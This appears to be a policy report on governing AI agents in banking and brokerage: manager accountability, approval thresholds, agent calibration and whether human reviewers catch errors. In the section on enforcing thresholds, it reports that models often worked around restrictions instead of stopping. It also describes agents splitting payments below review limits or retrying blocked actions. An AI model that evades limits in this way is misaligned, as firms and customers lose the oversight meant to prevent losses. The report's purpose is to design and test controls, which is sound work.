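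The regime has no senior role specifically for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard asks whether it should. The FCA's April 2026 changes to the regime mainly concerned criminal records checks and the approval process, but a second phase may revise the list of senior roles. A dedicated AI role would make it easy to find someone to question, but it could also let the head of retail banking pass the blame to a colleague who runs the technology. The head of retail banking should not be able to do this, because they decide to use the complaints agent and benefit from the savings.

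Mills found that the regime works well as long as a person makes the decisions. It becomes harder to apply when a person only approves an agent's actions, and harder still when a person only observes. A manager may then struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

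The FCA's October examples of good practice give senior managers only partial guidance. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, they describe senior managers who take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and seek expertise when they need it. The FCA also criticised firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, because staff then had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, said that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. This complaint is fair from a manager's point of view, since a manager advised to seek expertise still does not know how often to retest an agent or how much monitoring is enough.

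### FINRA's supervision rule

American brokers have a different structure. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to run a supervisory system that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. In practice, a broker has to:

1. write down its supervisory procedures;
2. put a registered principal, a manager who has qualified for the role, in charge of each type of business;
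3. assign every registered employee to a supervisor;
4. review transactions and relevant communications, and keep evidence of the reviews;
5. inspect its offices and review its business periodically.

Companion rules require the firm to test its supervisory system and require its chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes for maintaining that system.

Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their "associated persons", and software cannot be one. The rule therefore applies to an agent indirectly, through the employees who use it and the part of the business where it works. An agent's trades still need adequate supervision, as a person's do. But Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A supervisor who samples an experienced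 broker's trades on Monday can reasonably expect similar behaviour on Thursday, but has much less reason to expect it from an agent.

To decide whether a firm violated Rule 3110, FINRA would examine whether its supervisory system suited its business, whether it followed its own procedures and whether a supervisor ignored warning signs. A loss alone does not prove a violation. FINRA can sanction an individual supervisor as well as the firm, but the rule puts more weight on the firm's supervisory system, and less on a particular executive's area of responsibility, than the British regime does.

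### When the supplier changes the model

Both systems become harder to apply when the cause of a failure lies outside the firm. For example, a broker with customers in London and New York might use an agent, running on another company's language model, to sell fund holdings to cover customers' withdrawals. The provider updates the model on Sunday night without telling the broker. From Monday, the agent starts counting withdrawals planned for the rest of the year, and sells £3 million of funds too early for 400 customers. Every sale is below the agent's limit. Staff notice on Wednesday, when the funds have risen by 4% and buying them back costs an extra £120,000.

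The agent had permission to make each sale because the broker had limited the size of sales but had not linked them to withdrawals that were due. The log shows which agent sold the funds, but if it records the model's name without its version, the broker may need weeks to connect the error with the update.

The broker owes its customers compensation wherever the error started. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA's examples cover both tools a firm buys and tools that come inside another system. The broker may be able to recover some money from the provider under their contract, but its customers do not have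 to wait for that.

Whether the responsible executive is also at fault depends on what they did before Sunday. According to Aveni, a supplier of AI to financial firms, Mills raised this problem in the January speech that launched his review, asking what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly. The FSB gave a partial answer in its draft, advising firms to find out how a provider oversees updates and to secure contractual rights to information and audits. JPMorgan suggested that firms also assess how an agent would respond if an update changed the behaviour of a model it depends on.

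Suppose the executive had obtained the provider's contractual promise to give notice of model changes, had the agent repeat the same tests every morning, and had staff compare each day's sales with withdrawals due. If the provider broke its promise but the broker caught the problem on Monday evening, the executive would have a good defence, even though the broker would still have to compensate customers. Now suppose another executive accepted terms that let the provider change the model at any time, and tested the agent once before launch. The lack of notice would be a poor excuse, because the executive had been warned in the contract that changes could come without it.

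An earlier British case involving ordinary software supports this reading. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many could not use their accounts properly. Although the supplier had contributed to the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier adequately.

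The outcome in the United States would probably be similar. FINRA told brokers in 2021 that their duty to supervise extends to work they outsource. It would be hard to call a procedure reasonably designed if it relies on a single test and the supplier can replace the model overnight. Daily tests and comparisons would be much easier to defend.

The provider may never face a financial regulator. As Mills explains, British regulators gain direct oversight of a technology supplier only if the Treasury designates it as critical to the financial system. JPMorgan asked policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with customers. The bank would benefit from moving some of the burden to suppliers, but it is right about the problem. If JPMorgan needs help to get this information, a small broker is unlikely to get it by negotiating. A duty to give notice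 of significant model updates would cost the provider little and give the broker time to retest its agent.

### Are agents "synthetic employees"?

In its short-lived "synthetic employees" passage, the FSB asked firms to adapt their human resources controls and processes as they use more agents. The comparison has some merit. A new employee receives an identity, a job description, limited access to systems and a supervisor, and a well-run firm removes access the employee no longer needs after changing jobs. Agents need the same treatment, and a bank already has departments that know how to provide it. A bank that thought of its agents this way might be less likely to leave an old agent running with access that nobody remembers granting.

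Calling agents employees need not excuse their managers. A bank is responsible for what its clerks do at work, and under the same FSB draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

But human resources controls also depend on personal incentives and legal duties that agents do not have. Employees have a reason to follow the rules because they can lose a bonus, a job or a professional licence, but disciplining an agent has no such effect. Many British bank staff must also personally follow the regulator's conduct rules, which place no legal duties on software. Unlike a human workforce, a thousand copies of one agent may all make the same mistake on the same morning, and a supplier can change them all overnight. An annual appraisal or a promotion after a good first year would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent will act next.

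JPMorgan accepted that some controls for agents resemble those for employees, but asked the FSB to drop the employee label and focus on the capabilities that firms need. The FSB's final report dropped the label and instead warned that agents may misread their goals and change over time, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* and PYMNTS reported.

The new wording is more accurate and leads more directly to the controls that the broker in the example needed. If an agent may misread its goal, someone should check how it interpreted the goal, and if the agent may change, someone should retest it. The old label gave staff a familiar picture, but they would have had to know already which parts of it were wrong.

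### The risk of making a manager a scapegoat

Punishing an agent serves no useful purpose, so regulators hold people responsible, which some in the industry think is unfair. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the objection that holding senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome. The FCA replied that managers can reasonably be expected to have some understanding of these systems. In January, Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026) reported that legal experts wanted the regulator to close gaps in its rules that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

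The law already protects a manager who could not have known about an agent's error. The error does not prove that the manager was at fault, and the British regulator has to show which reasonable steps the manager failed to take. Parliament planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan in 2016 before it took effect. The FCA says in its guidance that it will judge managers by the circumstances at the time, not with hindsight.

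A manager also does not need to understand how a language model works internally. In the broker example, nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread a withdrawal schedule. But the executive could have known that the model might change, what the agent had permission to sell, and how soon someone would notice unusual sales. Executives regularly answer for things they could not do themselves, such as writing payment software or pricing complex derivatives. They are expected to employ people who can, and to question them.

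The objection is stronger when it concerns uncertainty, because the FCA has not made clear how much testing or monitoring it would accept. An investigation can last years and damage a manager's career even if it ends without a penalty. A cautious manager may therefore refuse useful agents or collect paperwork that protects only the manager. The FCA could reduce this risk by publishing worked examples of failures in which the manager had done enough.

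A firm can create a scapegoat by making an executive responsible for an agent without giving them a say over which agents the firm buys, how much it spends on monitoring or when it switches an agent off. Supervisors should therefore check that the executive has these powers before the firm deploys the agent.

Junior staff may be at greater risk of unfair blame than executives. If an employee has to approve 400 payments an hour and one is fraudulent, the approval log will show that the employee approved it. The Senior Managers Regime gives the regulator a reason to look at whoever in management decided that one person could check 400 payments an hour.

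## Intervention thresholds: when an agent must stop or ask

An intervention threshold is a condition, set in advance, at which an agent must stop, ask for approval or be halted. It affects how many of the agent's payments a bank employee has to approve in an hour. The simplest kind is an amount of money, like the £100 limit on the complaints agent's refunds. But a monetary limit misses actions that move no money but can lead to losses later. For example, a thief who gets an agent to change the phone number on a customer's account can then receive the customer's security codes.

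### Kinds of threshold

A bank could give its payments agent any of the following thresholds. The figures are only examples.

| Kind | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent asks before any payment above £2,000 | Many smaller payments |
| Cumulative exposure | It asks once its payments to one recipient pass £5,000 in a week | Payments to several accounts with the same owner |
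| Irreversibility | It asks before sending money the bank cannot recall, or deleting a record | Reversible errors that nobody notices in time |
| The agent's uncertainty | It asks when it puts its chance of being right below 95% | Confident mistakes |
| Departure from scope | It stops if the task needs a system or type of payment outside its written scope | Harmful actions within the scope |
| Condition of the customer or market | It asks if the customer has recently reported fraud, or stops if exchange rates move sharply | Conditions the bank has not yet recorded |

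Since each kind of threshold has gaps, firms need to combine them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a rule under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a £20 payment still needs approval if the bank could not get the money back.

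The right response also depends on which condition triggered it. An agent waiting for approval of one large payment can carry on with other payments, but one that has tried to open a system outside its scope should stop altogether, because it may have misunderstood the whole task.

### Forms of human oversight

In its June draft, the FSB described several forms of human oversight, including these:

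- human in the loop: a person approves every decision, which may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim;
- human on the loop: a person intervenes from time to time or when necessary, for instance when the system's confidence is low;
- human in command: people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits, without following each decision.

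The list also covers AI that helps people with monitoring, kill switches, and ways for customers to appeal against a decision.

One agent can work under all three forms, just as its level of autonomy can vary by refund. If the manager in command of the complaints agent raises its limit from £100 to £200, refunds between those amounts move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", although the agent is the same.

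The Asian Banker reads the draft as favouring "human in command" for agents. Someone must still choose the few actions that need approval. The draft suggested requiring it for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. For transactions above a certain value, it suggested approval by one or two people. It also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and having a person execute the payment.

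The October report gives broader advice on risk-based approval triggers. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, it links the intensity of oversight to the importance and risk of the use, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. These factors help a bank rank its agents but do not give it a numerical threshold.

### A simple rule for setting the number

A rough calculation needs four quantities:

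- p, the chance that an action is wrong;
- d, the chance that a reviewer catches the error;
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead;
- c, the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay.

Without a review, the expected loss from an action is p × L. A review leaves only the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The difference, p × d × L, is what the review saves on average. It pays when

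p × d × L > c,

and the threshold is the loss at which the two sides are equal:

L* = c / (p × d).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs £4, one payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.2%) and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The threshold is then 4 / (0.002 × 0.7), or about £2,860. For smaller losses, the bank would spend more on checking than it saved.

L is the loss, which may differ from the size of the payment. If the bank recovers none of the money it sends by mistake, it can let payments of up to £2,860 through without review. If it usually recovers half, the limit rises to about £5,700. The formula already does part of what a separate threshold for irreversible actions is meant to do.

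In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of the rule for the case in which a review always produces the right answer (d = 1). The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, and any other cut-off costs more on average. Their proof assumes that the agent estimates this chance correctly. They also show that any constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, whether they are too high or too low.

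The formula treats d as fixed, but d can fall as reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every additional request makes reviewers more likely to approve without looking, so sending them everything can be less safe than sending them less. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold, the number of reviews doubles and d falls from 70% to 35%. The formula then gives a threshold of about £5,700, so many of the new reviews are not worth their cost. Hiring another reviewer may cost less than the errors that get through, so the bank should not simply raise the threshold and accept poor reviews.

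*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) deals with this by adding a limit on reviewer-hours to the calculation, so a threshold is feasible only if the firm has enough staff to review everything above it. The calculation also counts the loss that remains after review, which firms may forget if they assume reviewed cases are safe.

### Losses that fall on other people

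A bank that uses the formula will naturally enter its own losses, but a misdirected payment may also cause a customer to miss a mortgage instalment or leave a supplier unable to pay its staff. If the total harm is three times the bank's own loss, the threshold, measured by the bank's loss, falls from £2,860 to about £950.

If an action would cost the bank £2,000 if it were wrong, a review saves the bank £2.80 on average but costs £4, so the bank will skip it. The same review saves society as a whole £8.40 on average. Actions with a potential loss to the bank between £950 and £2,860 are worth reviewing for society but not for the bank, and competition gives the bank little reason to review them at a loss. This is the main economic argument for letting a regulator help set the threshold.

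Making the bank compensate everyone it harms would also correct its calculation, but only for losses that someone can trace to it. Compensation fails for losses larger than the bank's capital, because the owners of a failed bank do not pay the rest.

### Split payments and repeated errors

Suppose the agent receives an invoice for £10,000 and pays it in five instalments of £2,000. Each payment is below the £2,860 threshold for human review, so nobody looks at any of them. If the invoice is fake, the bank loses the full £10,000.

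The bank was wrong to apply the formula to each payment separately. All five payments depend on the same judgement, that the invoice is genuine, so either all are right or all are wrong. One review of the invoice would save £14 on average and cost £4. The threshold should therefore apply to the total of all payments that depend on the same judgement. A payment system cannot identify which payments those are, but it can add up what the agent has sent to one recipient or against one invoice.

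Banks know this problem from money laundering, where criminals split cash deposits to stay below reporting limits. American banks must therefore add up a customer's cash deposits over a day, and splitting them to avoid reporting is a crime. An agent might split a payment without intending to deceive anyone, because the smaller payments went through and the large one did not.

The same reasoning applies to errors that an agent repeats across customers. If the complaints agent misreads the refund policy, it may underpay 1,000 customers by £30 each. A review that corrects only one of these cases saves about 4 pence on average. But if the review exposes the misreading and the bank can then correct all 1,000 cases, it protects £30,000 and is worth about £42. A bank should therefore check a sample of small cases, above all the first few after a change to the model or the policy.

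*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which errors spread because unreviewed actions build on other unreviewed actions. Without this effect, the cheapest policy is to review every action or none, but the spread of errors makes some review worthwhile even when one action's expected harm is only a third of the cost of checking it. In the paper's example, the best policy at that level is to review about a fifth of actions, rising to almost all of them once the harm reaches 80% of the cost. The model is conceptual and its parameters are illustrative, so a supervisor could use the reasoning but not the percentages.

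Correlated errors also weaken checks. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors catch 91% together, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. This is a serious problem for firms that want one AI model to check another. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three leading models to predict whether agents built on them would complete 100 software repairs. All three models agreed on the outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished repairs instead, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. A rule that lets a payment through whenever several models agree would offer much less protection than it appears to.

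### Rare and enormous losses

Nobody knows the value of p in the formula for the worst errors. Even 1,000 test cases without a mistake show only, with 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below about 0.3%.

Suppose a transfer could lose £50 million and a careful review by senior staff costs £400. With d still at 70%, skipping the review makes sense only if fewer than about one such transfer in 87,500 goes wrong. To show this with the same confidence, the bank would need roughly 260,000 error-free test cases, all similar to the real transfers. Few firms could run such a test, and the worst losses tend to happen in conditions that tests did not include.

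Estimating p is therefore pointless for such actions. The firm should always require approval for them or prohibit them. Supervisors can defend this rule without claiming to know how often agents fail, because the burden of review is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

Frequent, modest actions, by contrast, build up a record quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people step in according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that firms relax approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable. In the formula, a good record lowers p and raises the threshold. But the record covers only one version of the agent, so the threshold should fall back after a change of model or tools until the firm has retested the agent.

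### Agents that misjudge their own uncertainty

The agent could estimate p itself for each case and ask for help when its confidence is low. This works only if its estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the payments it rates 95% likely to be right are right. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 found agents to be overconfident.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated it. Kaddour and colleagues found large gaps when models judged repairs that agents had just finished. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. After they removed flawed or already solved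 problems, 87 remained. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on answering questions, and its figures below cover answers that the model rated at least 90% certain.

| Study | Task | Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
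| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open mathematical problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Answers with high confidence | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 82% |

Most of these tasks are much harder than paying an invoice, and the gaps would probably be smaller in routine banking work. But payment thresholds leave much less room for error. If an agent is 98% sure, p is 2% and the formula gives a threshold of about £290. If the agent is actually right 82% of the time, p is 18% and the threshold should be about £32.

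How overconfident an agent is depends on the model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open model with two small ones on computer tasks. The large model overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points and the small ones by 22 to 41. A firm that switches to a small model to save money may therefore need a stricter threshold.

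A model can estimate its accuracy well overall but badly on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including 20,000 loan applications. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its overall accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%. Yet its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high when the task was judging whether online comments were toxic. So a supplier's general calibration score is little help to a bank, which needs to test the agent on the bank's own loans or payments.

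Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, but only 5 of the other 70. A bank could use such scores to decide which cases reviewers see first, even if the percentages are too high. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) draws this distinction for finance. Sorting cases requires only the right order, but a trading agent that buys twice as many shares when it is twice as confident needs accurate percentages.

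A firm can turn a ranking into a threshold by using cases with known answers. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes such a method for reading invoices and other documents. The firm chooses the highest error rate it will accept. It then uses a separate set of test cases to find a confidence cut-off that keeps errors among the accepted items within that rate, and sends everything below the cut-off to a person. The statistical guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the test set.

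How much work this saves depends on the error rate a firm can tolerate. *Beveridge* (2026) presents models built to give calibrated probabilities, one of which could handle 76% of the decisions in its tests while staying 95% correct. In the payments example, a 5% error rate gives a threshold of about £114, which may be good enough for small refunds but not for paying suppliers. General language models did worse, partly because they gave between 23% and 67% of their answers the same top confidence, so no cut-off could separate the correct ones from the incorrect. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), almost nothing could safely go unreviewed at a 5% error limit when the results of five models were pooled. Individual models did better, but only within a narrow range of tasks, and the confidence scores were least reliable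 where the models were weakest.

Training can bring an agent's confidence closer to its actual results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its task results. In a simulated household, the average gap between the two fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But a gap of several points is still far too wide for payments where errors should be rarer than one in 500.

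### Why the threshold must sit outside the agent

Writing the threshold into an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent will stop and ask. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A written limit can keep an agent from finishing its task, which gives the agent a reason to work around it.

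Even a model that takes the rule into account may apply it badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking a person. With this warning, a small Qwen model's share of correct decisions about whether to ask rose only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length before deciding, and GPT-5-mini reached 87% with the same warning and more reasoning. After they trained the Qwen model to work through the cost calculation, its decisions were almost all correct, but only if the prompt included the accuracy of the prediction. Without that figure, the model invented one, and its score fell to about 84%. A bank that already knows the accuracy can do this calculation in a line of ordinary software instead of training a model.

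How often an agent asks for help can also change when its underlying model changes. In the same tests, GPT-5-nano asked for help about half the time when its prediction was 91% likely to be right, while GPT-5-mini asked that often only when the likelihood was down to 53%. If a supplier replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, the number of cases reaching reviewers could fall sharply even though the bank had not changed its policy.

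The payment system should enforce limits on cumulative exposure and irreversible actions as well as on the value of each payment. An agent that is unsure about a payment, even one of £50, can ask for a review, but its confidence should never remove a review that is already required. A £50,000 payment still has to wait even if the agent is 99.9% sure about it.

The system must also control changes to the threshold. Tang and colleagues give the example of someone telling an agent to "relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after-hours". (A drawdown is a fall in a portfolio's value from its peak.) The instruction leaves open which losses count, which accounts qualify and how to restore the checks if something goes wrong, and different agents may fill these gaps differently. Only an authorised person should be able to change the limit, by entering an exact value in the system.

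Outside enforcement covers only actions that pass through the controlled system. If the payments agent can e-mail suppliers, a block on large transfers will not prevent it from promising payment. The firm therefore has to restrict the agent's other permissions too. It should also count rejected attempts, so that it can stop an agent that keeps trying to make a blocked payment before the agent finds a way that works.

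### Should the regulator set the number?

A regulator could set the threshold itself, prescribe how firms must calculate it, or only require them to have one.

A fixed number is easy to examine and can account for harm to people outside the firm. It also stops firms from raising their limits to keep up with competitors. But the right number varies widely between firms. With the same reviewers and costs as before, a bank whose agent errs once in 2,000 payments has a threshold of about £11,400, while a bank whose agent errs once in 100 has a threshold of about £570. A single limit of £3,000 would waste money at the first bank and let through too many errors at the second. The second bank might also treat the official number as proof that its agent was safe.

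Requiring only that a threshold exists avoids this problem and is close to the FSB's voluntary advice. It would also suit GFMA, which opposed prescriptive rules. But an examiner could then check little more than whether the firm has written down a threshold. A bank that chose £100,000 because its staff were busy would still comply.

Regulating the method gives the examiner more to check. The firm would have to record its four figures and the evidence for them, include losses to customers and others, add up linked actions, and recalculate after any important change to the agent. If it had few cases, it would have to use a cautious estimate of p. The examiner could then ask, for example, why the firm assumed an error rate of 0.2% when the rate in its own sample was 1%.

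The weakness of this approach is that the firm supplies the figures and saves money if they are optimistic. Bank capital rules had the same problem. They let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators found that banks' models gave widely different results for similar risks. In 2017, international standard-setters agreed on a floor that limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement.

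Supervisors could combine method and number in the same way for agents. They could publish a cautious default limit for common actions such as refunds and supplier payments. A small firm could adopt the default without calculating its own, and a firm that wanted a higher limit would have to justify it with evidence. For irreversible actions whose harm falls mainly on others, such as sending a customer's savings to a new recipient, the supervisor could set a limit that no firm may exceed. This would answer much of GFMA's objection, because firms with good evidence would remain free to set their own limits for most uses.

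A firm will find d the hardest figure to support with evidence. It can count the errors its reviewers catch, but it may never learn of the ones they miss unless it deliberately inserts some.

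## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

Every approval threshold relies on the reviewer to notice mistakes. The payment examples used an invented catch rate of 70%, and experiments suggest that the real rate can be much lower. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. But some reviewers check carefully and look at the wrong thing, and others reject advice they should have followed.

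### Meaningful and nominal oversight

In its June draft, the FSB called oversight meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Nominal oversight exists mainly so that the firm can show it has met a requirement.

An employee who approves an agent's payments needs the ability to catch errors, which means having the original invoice, enough knowledge to recognise a false one and enough time to read it. The employee also needs the authority to block a payment without first persuading a manager, and an incentive to use it, which means that the bank does not judge staff only by how many payments they clear. If one of these is missing, the approval log will look much the same as it would under good oversight.

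Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that assess consumers' creditworthiness. The company that develops the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
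- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles therefore cover overseers' ability and authority, but not their incentive to catch errors. They also do not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A lender could train overseers about automation bias without ever finding out whether the training helped.

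*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, argued that the Act should require tests of whether human oversight works. In an experiment its writers ran, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, offers a possible model. It treats human review as a control that a company must test like any other, including its timing and the ways it can fail.

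### Experiments with lenders and borrowers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to a bank's work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About a third decided alone, another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

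The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the biased AI favoured men. The AI's bias affected the result despite the warning and the human decision-maker.

Yet even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A bank that simply told its reviewers to be more sceptical could make this worse, because they might reject more good advice along with the bad.

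The experiment used repayments in an investment game in place of real loans, and each decision involved one recommendation about two people. It is good evidence of how professionals weigh a recommendation, but it did not test whether they can find one faulty step in a long piece of work.

Explaining an algorithm's decisions to reviewers can make them worse at judging those decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the FCA, reports an experiment in which 8,860 British adults judged an algorithm's decisions on five hypothetical credit applications and earned money for correct answers. Some saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm, while others learned more about how it reached its decisions. Those who learned more felt more confident in their ability to judge the decisions, but judged them worse on average.

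The list of data helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may hide the error, or may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sound. The participants were members of the public imagining themselves as applicants, so trained bank staff might do better. A bank should still test explanations by counting the errors its reviewers catch, since asking reviewers whether an explanation helped could give the wrong answer.

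### How common automation bias is

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that matched their jobs. This suggests that weak incentives cause much of the automation bias.

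The finding is only partly reassuring for banks. Their reviewers are usually experts, but one who has to clear 400 payments an hour has the same reason to hurry as the online workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A bank creates the same problem if staff can approve a payment with one click but must write a report to reject it.

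Training or a sense of duty may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification on their own, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The public switched to the AI's wrong answer, an error called automation bias, in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

These low rates may not apply to payment approvals, where reviewers normally see the agent's answer before forming their own. The experiment also counted only wrong advice that people followed. It left out problems they overlooked because the AI had not mentioned them, as could happen when an agent never checks a supplier's bank details.

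### Reviewing work that took many steps

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual forms of human oversight assume the system is a classifier, which gives a person one output to accept or reject. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its final result may show no trace of an early mistake.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short computer programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error but passed an automatic check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants corrected 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

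Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

| What the participant did | Errors left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

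In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's bills but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have. A payments reviewer can similarly miss a false account number by checking only that the amount and date match the invoice.

Reviewers with more programming skill corrected more of the hidden errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of the errors and the six beginners corrected 17%, though these groups are small. The difference is a reason for a bank to choose reviewers who could do the agent's task themselves.

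A better record of the agent's steps may help less than one would expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

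In the last study, participants judged finished tasks using either the ordinary record of steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. Some defended wrong answers by saying the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

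Both experiments were small, used no financial tasks and lasted about an hour or a few hours per person. They make it plausible that a bank's reviewers miss many errors while feeling sure of their work, but the bank would have to measure how often its own reviewers miss them.

### What override rates can reveal

Banks already have some of the data on whether reviewers catch an agent's errors. The FSB's draft advised them to track when people override an AI and look for patterns. It also suggested investigating reviewers who always approve, and those who override so often that the agent may be faulty.

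A low override rate is hard to interpret. If one payment in 500 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer will override only 0.2% of payments. About 67% of batches of 200 payments will contain no error, and a perfect reviewer would approve every payment in those batches, as would a reviewer who never looks. A run of 2,000 approvals is suspicious, because a perfect reviewer would have less than a 2% chance of producing it.

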